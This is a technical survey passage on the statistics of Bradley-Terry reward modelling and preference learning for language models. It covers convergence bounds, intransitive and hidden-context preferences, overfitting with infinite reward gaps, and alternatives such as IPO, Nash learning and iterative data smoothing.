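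With α = 1, ν = 2 and d = 10, the divergence shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/7), ignoring the logarithms and the depth. A typical error in probability shrinks like the square root of the divergence, so halving the error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many comparisons. Real language models have far larger representations, with 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B. At that size, halving even the divergence would take 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many comparisons. The theorem thus shows that the method converges in principle, but it doesn't explain why a real reward model learns anything useful from tens of thousands of pairs. Real rewards presumably depend on the representation in a much simpler way than the theorem allows for.

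Two other theorems bound the error in the rewards themselves. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies a fixed set of possible responses whose rewards vary smoothly with the prompt. Like the bound by Pukdee and colleagues, its bound divides by a measure of connectivity, because a low loss alone doesn't guarantee accurate rewards.

*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a freely fitted score and adds a neural network for circumstances that change between comparisons, such as a tennis player's age. The paper's theorem covers both the scores and the network, and no method can achieve a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The method suits items that are compared repeatedly in varying circumstances better than responses that appear only once.

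The table shows how many more comparisons it takes to halve each result's bound on the typical error, again for ν = 2 and d = 10 and ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Result | What becomes more accurate | Increase in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, free rewards only | Rewards | 4 times |
| Sun, Shen and Ton | Preference probabilities | 128 times |
| Luo, Fang and colleagues | Free scores and the network's function | Up to 128 times |
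| Luo, Ge and colleagues | Rewards | 16,384 times |

The last figure may be due more to a loose proof than to a harder problem. None of these theorems explains why gradient descent would find a good minimum in a neural network. Sun, Shen and Ton assume that it does, and Luo, Ge and colleagues do not study optimisation.

A larger network is more likely to satisfy the third premise, that the network can represent the true rewards, but it needs more training data because it can represent more functions. In a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons and ten-dimensional prompts, Luo, Ge and colleagues varied the network from 64 to about 20 million parameters. Performance improved as the network grew, then worsened. A wide range of sizes came close to the best result, so a developer can choose a size without knowing how smooth the true reward is.

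### Accurate probabilities with inaccurate rewards

A model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still get the size of the rewards wrong. The better response wins 99.33% of the time when the reward gap is 5, and 99.75% of the time when it is 6.

The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so an error in the reward gap causes an error at most a quarter as large in the probability. There is no limit on how much larger the error in the gap can be than the error in the probability, because converting from probability to gap means dividing by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. The same factor appears when Sun, Shen and Ton turn their bound on probabilities into one on rewards.

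Such errors barely raise the loss. If the true gap is 5, predicting 6 raises the expected loss by 0.0025. If the true gap is 0, predicting 1 raises it by 0.12, which is 49 times as much. To make the true gap 20 times as likely as the wrong one, a developer would need about 1,200 comparisons in the first case and about 25 in the second.

When labellers compare a pair directly and the gap is large, each extra unit of gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by about 2.7. Estimating a gap to a standard error of 0.2 takes about 3,800 comparisons at a gap of 5, 10,100 at 6, and 550,000 at 10. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that learning under the Bradley-Terry model can therefore require a number of samples that is exponential in the largest reward.

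Responses of intermediate quality can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose two further responses divide a gap of 6 into three gaps of 2, and labellers compare only neighbours. The errors of the three links add up, but a standard error of 0.2 now requires about 2,100 comparisons in total instead of 10,100. For a gap of 10 split into five links, about 6,000 are enough. With links of this size, the total grows with the square of the gap rather than exponentially. This supports the advice of Sun, Shen and Ton to compare responses that are fairly close in reward. The reduction relies on the Bradley-Terry premise, as does every inference along a chain.

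How accurate the rewards need to be depends on how a developer uses them. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling them all would not change which response is picked. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a reward model by how often it ranks pairs incorrectly. They prove that if this error rate is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate, even if the rewards are far off in size.

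Large reward gaps even help with picking the best response. Luo, Ge and colleagues bound the average true reward lost by following the learned rewards. In general, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the learned rewards. If the best response nearly always wins by a clear margin, the bound approaches the squared error itself. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.001 instead of 0.1.

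Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does use the size of the rewards, because the optimal language model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model produces an excellent response once for every 400 times it produces an ordinary one, and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 5, the optimised model produces the excellent response 27% of the time. If they differ by 6, it does so 50% of the time, although labellers' choices between the two responses would be almost the same in both cases.

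## What training recovers when no single reward explains the preferences

Suppose labellers have fixed preferences, but no set of rewards reproduces them through the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then converges to the rewards that minimise the average divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, though this minimum is above zero. The Bradley-Terry model with those rewards is the projection of the preference distribution. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the estimates as "pulled toward the best transitive approximation". (A transitive model cannot favour A over B, B over C and C over A.) More data brings the learned model closer to the projection but does not reduce the projection's distance from the true preferences.

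When rewards can vary freely across responses, the projection makes each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, as Elo ratings do, with each pair weighted by how often the developer samples it. The predictions for individual pairs can still all be wrong.

### A test with a known answer

Pukdee and colleagues used this balance to build preferences that break the Bradley-Terry model without changing the projection. In the running example, where A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, A beats each of B and C 73.1% of the time, and B beats C half the time. Shifting 10 percentage points around the loop makes A beat B 83.1% of the time, B beat C 60% and A beat C 63.1%. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, each response gains as many wins as it loses, so the best-fitting rewards are still 1, 0 and 0. Every prediction is then off by 10 percentage points, however many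 labels there are.

The experiment did this with up to 20 loops for each prompt, then trained the same small network on the original and on the altered preferences. The table gives the typical error in the rewards and the average error in the preference probabilities.

| Labelled pairs | Reward error, original | Reward error, altered | Probability error, original | Probability error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
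| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

Both networks approached the same rewards, but the one trained on the altered preferences kept a much larger error in its probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues chose the size of the shift, so the 6.6 points do not estimate how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits real preferences.

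### A cycle of three responses

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If a developer samples all three pairs equally often, every response wins half its comparisons. The best-fitting rewards are therefore equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

Suppose the developer samples only A against B and B against C. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.847, so training puts A 0.847 above B and B 0.847 above C. The gap between A and C is then 1.695, and the model predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. Neither the training loss nor held-out comparisons of the same two pairs would show the error, because the model fits both pairs perfectly.

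| Share of comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: B beats C | Predicted: A beats C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 84.5% | A, B, C |
| 44%, 44%, 11% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 69.5% | A, B, C |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | tie |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | C, B, A |
| True preferences | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | none |

In the second row, one in nine comparisons is between A and C, and labellers usually choose C. The model still predicts that A beats C 69.5% of the time, because the other two pairs outweigh this evidence. In the fourth row, the ranking is reversed. The labellers' preferences are the same throughout, and only the developer's choice of pairs differs.

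### The best-fitting reward depends on sampling

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this dependence on the response distribution is general. They assume that the developer draws both responses independently from one distribution, can set each response's reward independently, and has unlimited labels. If the best-fitting rewards get even one pair's preference probability wrong, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different rewards.

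The proof uses the balance of wins, which means that under the best-fitting rewards, each response's predicted win rate against a fresh draw equals its true win rate. In the cycle, suppose A, B and C are drawn equally often, and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. A's true and predicted win rates are then both 50%. But the model predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, when the true rate is 70%.

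Now make B more common, so that it accounts for two thirds of the draws and A and C for a sixth each. A's true win rate rises to 60%, while the old rewards still predict 50%. They no longer balance, so the new best-fitting rewards must differ from them. (These draws produce the second row of the table.)

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, some of the methods for choosing pairs described earlier change only how fast the reward model learns. Otherwise, training on a language model's own responses also changes what the reward model converges to. The language model writes a different mix of responses after each round, so the best-fitting rewards change even though the labellers' preferences stay the same.

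Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three responses C > A > B, another ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them A > B > C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled labels contain a cycle with win rates of 67%.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

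The labeller's identity is an example of hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. Other examples are the instruction the labeller was following and a passing lapse of judgement. The reward model has to combine all these contexts into one number per response, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove how.

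A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently, that labels are unlimited and that pairs are sampled uniformly. Under those conditions, the learned rewards rank the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

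This result also follows from the balance of wins. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, because the sigmoid rises with the reward gap. Predicted and actual win rates are equal at the optimum, so its actual win rate is higher too. The same argument holds for the unequal sampling that Munos and colleagues consider, where rewards rank responses by their win rate against the distribution the developer samples from.

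Whether this is a good way to combine preferences depends on what the developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 1.2 units, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, so it gets the lower reward.

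No other method of learning from comparisons alone could reliably avoid this. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would do harm on average (−0.4 units), yet every label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons with hidden context cannot always reveal which response has the higher average benefit. They also show that the two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but a systematic difference between rich and poor students does not.

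One argument for the Borda count is that it gives less weight to extreme benefits and harms than an average would. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the rule rewards strategic answers, a drawback known from voting theory. A labeller who wants response A to come first can help it by voting against A's closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other response.

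### When preferences replace frequencies

The reward that best fits truthful labels may still be the wrong quantity for a task. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied a language model that reads a description of a robot's planned action and gives a probability for each possible outcome. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube towards a goal, past an object that it must not touch. Each push has 12 conceivable outcomes, defined by where the cube ends up, whether it drops and whether anything touches the protected object. They simulated every push under all 80 combinations of friction, delay and small position errors, which aren't in the model's input, so they knew exactly how often each outcome occurred.

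They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on these frequencies. On new layouts, its estimate of the probability of a drop or a forbidden contact was off by 2.4 points on average. They then continued training on comparisons. For each comparison, a program drew two candidate outcomes and one actual outcome, and a judge chose the candidate closer to the actual outcome. The loss was the Bradley-Terry loss with the log-probability of an outcome as its reward, which is DPO with β = 1 and a constant reference model.

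Before this training, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that none of the 80 simulations produced. Afterwards it put between 33 and 43% there, depending on the number of comparisons and the random seed. Shi and colleagues had calculated in advance that the optimum of the loss would put 37.9% there. Increasing the number of comparisons per push from 16 to 1,024 did not reduce the shift.

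A smaller example shows where the probability comes from. Suppose that a cube stops on the target 90% of the time and falls off the table 10% of the time, but never stops in between. When it stops on the target, "in between" is closer to the truth than "off the table" and wins that comparison. When it falls off, "in between" is closer than "on target" and wins that one. An outcome that never happens therefore wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting probabilities are:

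| Outcome | How often it occurs | Optimum of the Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 90% | 81.1% |
| In between | 0% | 15.8% |
| Off the table | 10% | 3.1% |

No rewards fit these preferences exactly, and even an exact fit could give positive probability to outcomes that never occur. Each label records which candidate is closer to what happened, so an outcome that never occurs can still win often if it is close to outcomes that do, and any outcome that sometimes wins ends up with a positive probability.

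Someone who knows how the judge decides can recover the outcome frequencies from the same labels. "On target" beats "in between" only when the cube stops on the target, so that happens 90% of the time. "Off the table" beats "in between" only when the cube falls off, so that happens 10% of the time, and the cube never stops in between. Shi and colleagues used the judge's rule to train a second copy of the model. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all actual outcomes that would have produced the recorded label. Trained on the same comparisons, 64 for each push, this copy put 0.5 to 0.6% of its probability on outcomes that never happen, compared with 39 to 43% for the Bradley-Terry copy.

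Part of the shift depends on the setting. About 17 to 21 of the misplaced points went to physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that has dropped below the table top but lies on the table. Without those outcomes, the two losses still differed by 29 points over six seeds. A finer grid of 252 simulations per push, which could catch outcomes that were absent only because they are rare, reduced the misplaced probability by only about 14%.

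The practical harm was smaller than one would expect from the shift in probability. The model still gave the highest probability to the right outcome about 94% of the time. But when it used a risk threshold chosen before the extra training, it wrongly rejected 13% of pushes instead of 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss in utility, though this required the true frequencies that comparisons were supposed to replace. Without the impossible outcomes, the average loss in utility was below 1 point.

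Only the loss differed between the two copies, so the experiment is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss caused the shift. But it used one simulated task, one small model and one judge, so it can't show how large such shifts are elsewhere. The optimum doesn't depend on the model, so a larger model trained to convergence on the same comparisons would have the same target. Shi and colleagues did not test DPO with an ordinary reference model or a smaller β. Chatbot developers usually want good responses rather than common ones, so the result matters mainly when someone treats a preference-trained model's probabilities as forecasts.

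### Limited attention

Labellers can also fail to notice a difference that they would care about. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models this by writing the log odds of a choice as

log odds = default + attention × considered gap

The considered gap is the difference between the rewards the labeller would give the two options in a pair after taking everything relevant into account. The default covers habits such as favouring familiar formats. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the learned rewards differ from the considered rewards only in scale, but if attention varies between pairs, in general no rewards fit the preferences.

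The paper gives an example in which the projection reverses the considered ranking. Let A, B and C have considered rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers clearly see that B is better than C, but hardly notice A's larger advantage over C. This could happen if B points out a mistake that C makes, while A simply avoids it. With one of the scales the paper considers, no defaults and equal sampling, the numbers are:

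| Pair | Considered gap | Attention | True win rate of the better response | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet training ranks B above A, with fitted rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This happens because the rewards follow the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. B beats C so often that its average is 64.1%, compared with 59.9% for A. Sampling A against B much more often would put A back above B, but the developer would have to know which pair needed the extra samples.

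In general, a larger network or more labels of the same kind cannot recover the considered rewards, because any set of rewards could produce exactly the observed choices under some combination of attention and defaults. For example, a close vote may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few labellers noticed.

Checking the odds around loops of comparisons reveals some of these distortions. The paper reports this check for 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, after excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only 5% of the time. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

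After correcting for noise, giving each language model a single score loses little information, about 0.0013 bits per vote. The votes pool many users and prompts, so the cycles may come from disagreement instead of limited attention. A low cyclic share also doesn't show that the scores match considered judgements. If everyone has the same bias towards concise answers, rewards can fit the biased preferences perfectly, and the test won't detect the bias.

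### Is a correct ranking enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would then be good enough, and errors in the predicted probabilities would not matter. This is a good answer to some of the problems above. In the robot experiment, the most probable outcome was usually still right, and the Chatbot Arena votes fit a single ranking closely. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards.

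But the argument only works if there is a true ranking, and a cycle has none. The projection still produces a ranking, and which one depends on the pairs the developer chose. The attention example is stronger evidence against the argument, because there a correct ranking exists and every majority agrees with it, yet the projection still gets it wrong. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary binary classifier instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss, but the classifier also gives each response one number, so it can't represent a cycle either.

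Ranking single responses is also not enough when a developer optimises a language model that writes a mixture of responses. Munos and colleagues show this with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose the rewards are 0 for A, log 9 for B and log 2 for C, and the language model must write A twice as often as B. Writing A two thirds of the time and B one third gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 from always writing C, but always writing C wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture. The constraint is artificial, but a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model can have a similar effect.

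When one score per response is enough, the developer can at least choose the projection deliberately. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) first estimates the preference probability for each pair, then finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the log odds. It weights every pair equally, so the target doesn't depend on how often each pair was sampled. This suits a leaderboard of language models that people compare thousands of times, but it would be hard to apply to responses that appear in a single comparison. It would also still rank B above A in the attention example.

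### Models without a single reward

Some alternatives keep the rewards and also model the part of the preferences that rewards can't explain. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* writes the log odds of each pair as a difference in rewards plus a cyclic term. For the cycle with 70% win rates, the rewards would be equal and the cyclic term would be 0.847 for each step around the loop.

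Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. This model can represent any cycle but no longer defines a best response, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, a language model that no other language model beats in more than half of comparisons. In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium writes each of A, B and C a third of the time. A language model that always wrote A would lose 70% of its comparisons with one that always wrote C.

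The equilibrium also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In another of their examples, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. A language model trained to maximise a learned reward always writes the same response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch it to a different one. The same change shifts the equilibrium's probabilities only slightly.

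Munos and colleagues add that a preference model is largely insensitive to which responses the developer samples, because it predicts each pair directly. This holds only if the model is flexible enough to fit every sampled pair, and it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for pairs missing from the data. A preference model also loses the efficiency that a reward model gets from pooling data across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model is nearly right, as it is for the Chatbot Arena votes, the extra flexibility may add more error from noise than it removes through better fit.

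Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a distribution of rewards for each response. A wide distribution is a sign that judgments of the response differ between people or between instructions. They tested this method on HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input does not include which instruction applied. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response a higher reward than a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. It also shows how accurately each model judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

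| Reward model | Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Usual | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Usual | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by near-worst case | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row ranks responses by the reward at the bottom 1% of their distribution, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Ranking by the distribution's average did worse than the usual model, so the improvement came from the more cautious ranking rule, which is a value judgement by the developer. In the college example, this rule would favour mentioning the grant only if leaving it out looked worse for low-income students than mentioning it did for wealthy ones. Comparisons alone may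 not reveal whether it did.

Preference models and reward distributions both learn from the same labels, so neither can distinguish equally good options from options whose difference labellers missed. Separating these cases requires another kind of measurement, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* suggests recording how long people take to decide. It reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits per trial), while their response times contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This has not been tested on people comparing long chatbot responses, where reading time would make the signal harder to interpret.

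## When gaps grow without limit and the model overfits

Training recovers the labellers' preferences only if data are plentiful. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the chosen response in each pair has a recorded win rate of 100%. A flexible model can fit these recorded rates instead of the true ones.

### Separable data

A dataset is separable for a given model if some setting of the model's parameters ranks every training pair as labelled. If the model can assign each response any reward independently, only contradictory labels make a dataset inseparable, such as "A over B" together with "B over A", or a cycle like "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Ordinary preference data contain few contradictions, because a typical response appears in only one pair.

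Suppose a linear layer with weights u gives every training pair a positive gap. Doubling u doubles all the gaps, which lowers every pair's loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)). Repeated doubling brings the loss as close to zero as we like, but it never reaches zero, so no finite u minimizes it.

For the single label "A over B" and free rewards, we can calculate how fast the gap grows. Each step widens it by 2η × error weight. If the steps are small, the gap z after t steps satisfies

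z + e^z − 1 = 2ηt

Once z is large, e^z outweighs the other terms on the left, and z is approximately log(2ηt). With η = 0.1 and a true win rate of 73.1% for A, training proceeds as follows:

| Gap | Predicted probability that A wins | Steps needed | Loss on the training label | Expected loss on a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 14 | 0.313 | 0.582 |
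| 2 | 88.1% | 42 | 0.127 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 762 | 0.007 | 1.351 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 110,000 | 0.00005 | 2.689 |

Once the gap exceeds about 2.2, the model predicts new labels worse than it did before training. It still ranks A above B, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

### The direction of a linear layer

The weights of a linear layer also grow without limit on separable data, but their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that after t steps u is approximately û × log t. Here û is the widest separator, the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. It also appears in the theorem about words that never occur in training. The result holds for any starting point if the step size is small enough.

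When gaps are large, the error weight is close to e^(−gap). A pair with a gap of 5 has about 148 times the error weight of a pair with a gap of 10, so the pairs with the smallest gaps come to determine the direction. If labels are noisy, some of these pairs will be mislabelled.

Copying a pair many times multiplies its influence by a constant, but that influence also shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, which eventually outweighs the constant. In the limit, the direction depends on which pairs are in the dataset, not on how often each occurs. This limit can be extremely far away. Suppose representations measure accuracy and length, and the dataset has two kinds of pairs. In one, the chosen response is 1 unit more accurate and 3 units longer. In the other, it is 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit shorter. The widest separator puts all its weight on accuracy.

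If both kinds of pair are equally common, the first update gives accuracy and length the same weight. The weight on length then settles near 0.27, while the weight on accuracy keeps growing and is ten times as large after about 200 steps at η = 0.1. If the longer response wins in 99% of the pairs, the weights still converge to the same direction, but the weight on length settles near 1.42, and the weight on accuracy takes about 270 million steps to become ten times as large.

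The loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, while the error in direction usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep improving even when its training loss is already tiny and its loss on held-out data is rising. They point out that the result is specific to gradient descent, and Adam leads to a different direction. For most reward models, training stops long before either limit matters.

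### A single wrong label

Rewards can grow without limit even if the dataset as a whole isn't separable. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0, as in the running example. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The gap between A and B ends up close to 1, but the only evidence about C is one label. That label is "A over C" with probability 0.73, which makes the best-fitting reward for C infinitely low. If it is instead "C over A", which has probability 0.27, C's reward ends up infinitely far above A's, and a language model optimised against these rewards would always write C.

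This problem can provably occur at any sample size above 500. Suppose each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of being between A and C. The probability that exactly one is between them is about 37%, and the probability that exactly one is and its label is wrong is about 10% (the theorem guarantees at least 9%). With more responses like C, the probability that this happens to at least one of them approaches 1. This is consistent with the convergence result for unlimited data, which assumes that the comparison distribution stays fixed as the dataset grows.

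Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. If all rewards start equal, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. With 731 wins for A over B and one wrong label in C's favor, those differences are 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C. Zhu and colleagues think this is why training for one or two passes works well.

With η = 0.1 and full passes over the data, the gap between A and B comes within about 2% of its true value in 100 steps. C overtakes A only after about 6,000 steps, which leaves plenty of time to stop training in between.

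Wins minus losses is a crude measure of quality. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that wins 9 of 10 scores only 8. Early stopping leaves rarely compared responses near the starting reward. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a penalty, but it is one only relative to responses that have done well. C still ends up above B, which has lost many comparisons.

### Replacing labels with the model's predictions

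Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. At first, each label gives the recorded winner a probability of 1. After each training step, the program moves every label a fraction s of the way towards the model's current prediction. With s = 0.7 and a prediction of 0.6, a label of 1 becomes 0.72.

For pairs that labellers compared often, the rewards fit the observed win rates before the labels have changed much. For rare pairs, the labels drift towards the model's initial prediction of 50% before the rewards have moved far. The method therefore learns from frequent comparisons, while isolated ones have little effect on the rewards.

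With free rewards that start at 0, we can work out where this process ends. Each training step changes the rewards in proportion to the labels minus the predictions. Each smoothing step shrinks that same difference by moving the labels. The total change in the rewards is therefore proportional to the total change in the labels. For small steps, the final rewards are those that minimise

ordinary loss + (s / 2η) × sum of squared rewards

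If η is 50 times s, the example with the wrong label ends with A at 0.46, C at 0.03 and B at −0.49. The gap between A and B is 0.95, slightly below the true value, and C stays below A.

In a single-seed simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, the expected loss eventually rose under ordinary training but kept falling with smoothing. Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from HH-RLHF. They took the true rewards from a reward model with 6 billion parameters and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Models trained the ordinary way began to overfit after one or two passes, whereas those trained with smoothing improved until they converged. When a language model was optimised against the ordinary reward model, the true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps, but it kept rising with the smoothed reward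 model.

Part of the steady improvement may come from a form of early stopping, because at the end of each pass the program restored the version of the model with the lowest loss on validation data.

### Labels that never vary

Infinite gaps can come from having too few labels, but they can also occur with unlimited data if the same response always wins. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, labels vary only because labellers differ. If one AI judge with consistent preferences labels the whole dataset, the labels for a given pair don't vary, so every true preference probability is 0 or 1.

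*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B, RLHF and DPO lead to a language model that never writes B, however large the KL penalty's weight β is. The Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between A and B, and the optimal language model multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by e^(gap/β). This problem is more common when each pair has few labels. Even if A wins only 80% of the time, three labels will all favour A in 51% of cases.

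"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that a separate reward model offers some protection against overfitting. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy during reinforcement learning. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error. In terms of the implicit reward gap, the loss for a labelled pair is

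(gap − 1/2)² / β²

A gap larger than 1/2 now raises the loss, so for a pair that always has the same label, the gap stops growing at 1/2. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's ends at e⁵ (about 148) times its value under the reference model.

IPO estimates a different reward from Bradley-Terry, not the same reward more cautiously. A response's IPO reward is its average probability of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution. In the running example with uniform sampling, this is 0.654 for A and 0.423 for both B and C, so the gap is 0.231, compared with 1 under Bradley-Terry. Like the Borda count, the IPO reward depends on which responses labellers compare. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial problems, not on language models.

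A limited gap can also be too small to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a language model can reach zero IPO loss and still generate the rejected response more often than the preferred one. If the reference model generated the rejected response B 1,000 times as often as the preferred response A, a 148-fold change in A's favor would still leave B nearly seven times as likely as A.

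### Pairs made from the best of N responses

To build preference pairs, many developers sample N responses to a prompt and label the best one as chosen. The rejected response is either the worst of the N or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse what reward models learn from these pairs when the judge ranks responses by a fixed hidden reward.

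In both designs the better response of a pair always wins, so if rewards are unrestricted, no finite rewards minimize the loss. The target becomes finite if the rejected response comes from a separate draw, because the rejected response is then sometimes better than the chosen one and both orders appear in the data. The two responses are also independent, so the target is again a log density ratio.

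Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the language model writes each a third of the time. The targets are:

| Rejected response | Gap A–B, N = 2 | Gap B–C, N = 2 | Gap A–B, N = 8 | Gap B–C, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random other response from the same N | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Worst of the same N | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Separate ordinary sample | 0.51 | 1.10 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
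| Worst of N separate samples | 1.61 | 1.61 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

All the finite targets rank the responses correctly, but the size of their gaps depends on N and on how often the language model writes each response, not on how much better A is than B. If a developer later uses these rewards with a KL penalty, choosing a different N would in effect change the strength of the penalty.

If the rewards are bounded, the two practical designs also have finite optima. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these optima approach the targets of the matching independent designs as N grows. The average squared difference in gaps is at most proportional to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random, and it shrinks exponentially when the rejected response is the worst one. These bounds allow large differences when N is small.

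A larger N widens the target gaps, which makes pairs easier to rank correctly, but it also lowers connectivity by concentrating the comparisons on few responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8, while a larger N was more accurate on small datasets. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller dataset used a quarter of the labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses. Even with large UltraFeedback datasets, a small N was never more accurate than a large one.

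The target gap between two responses also grows faster with N if the language model writes many responses whose quality falls between theirs. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF by changing how often responses of different quality appeared among the candidates. Accuracy improved with more low-scoring responses and fell substantially with more high-scoring ones. They attribute this to the mediocre responses that lie between harmful and acceptable ones.

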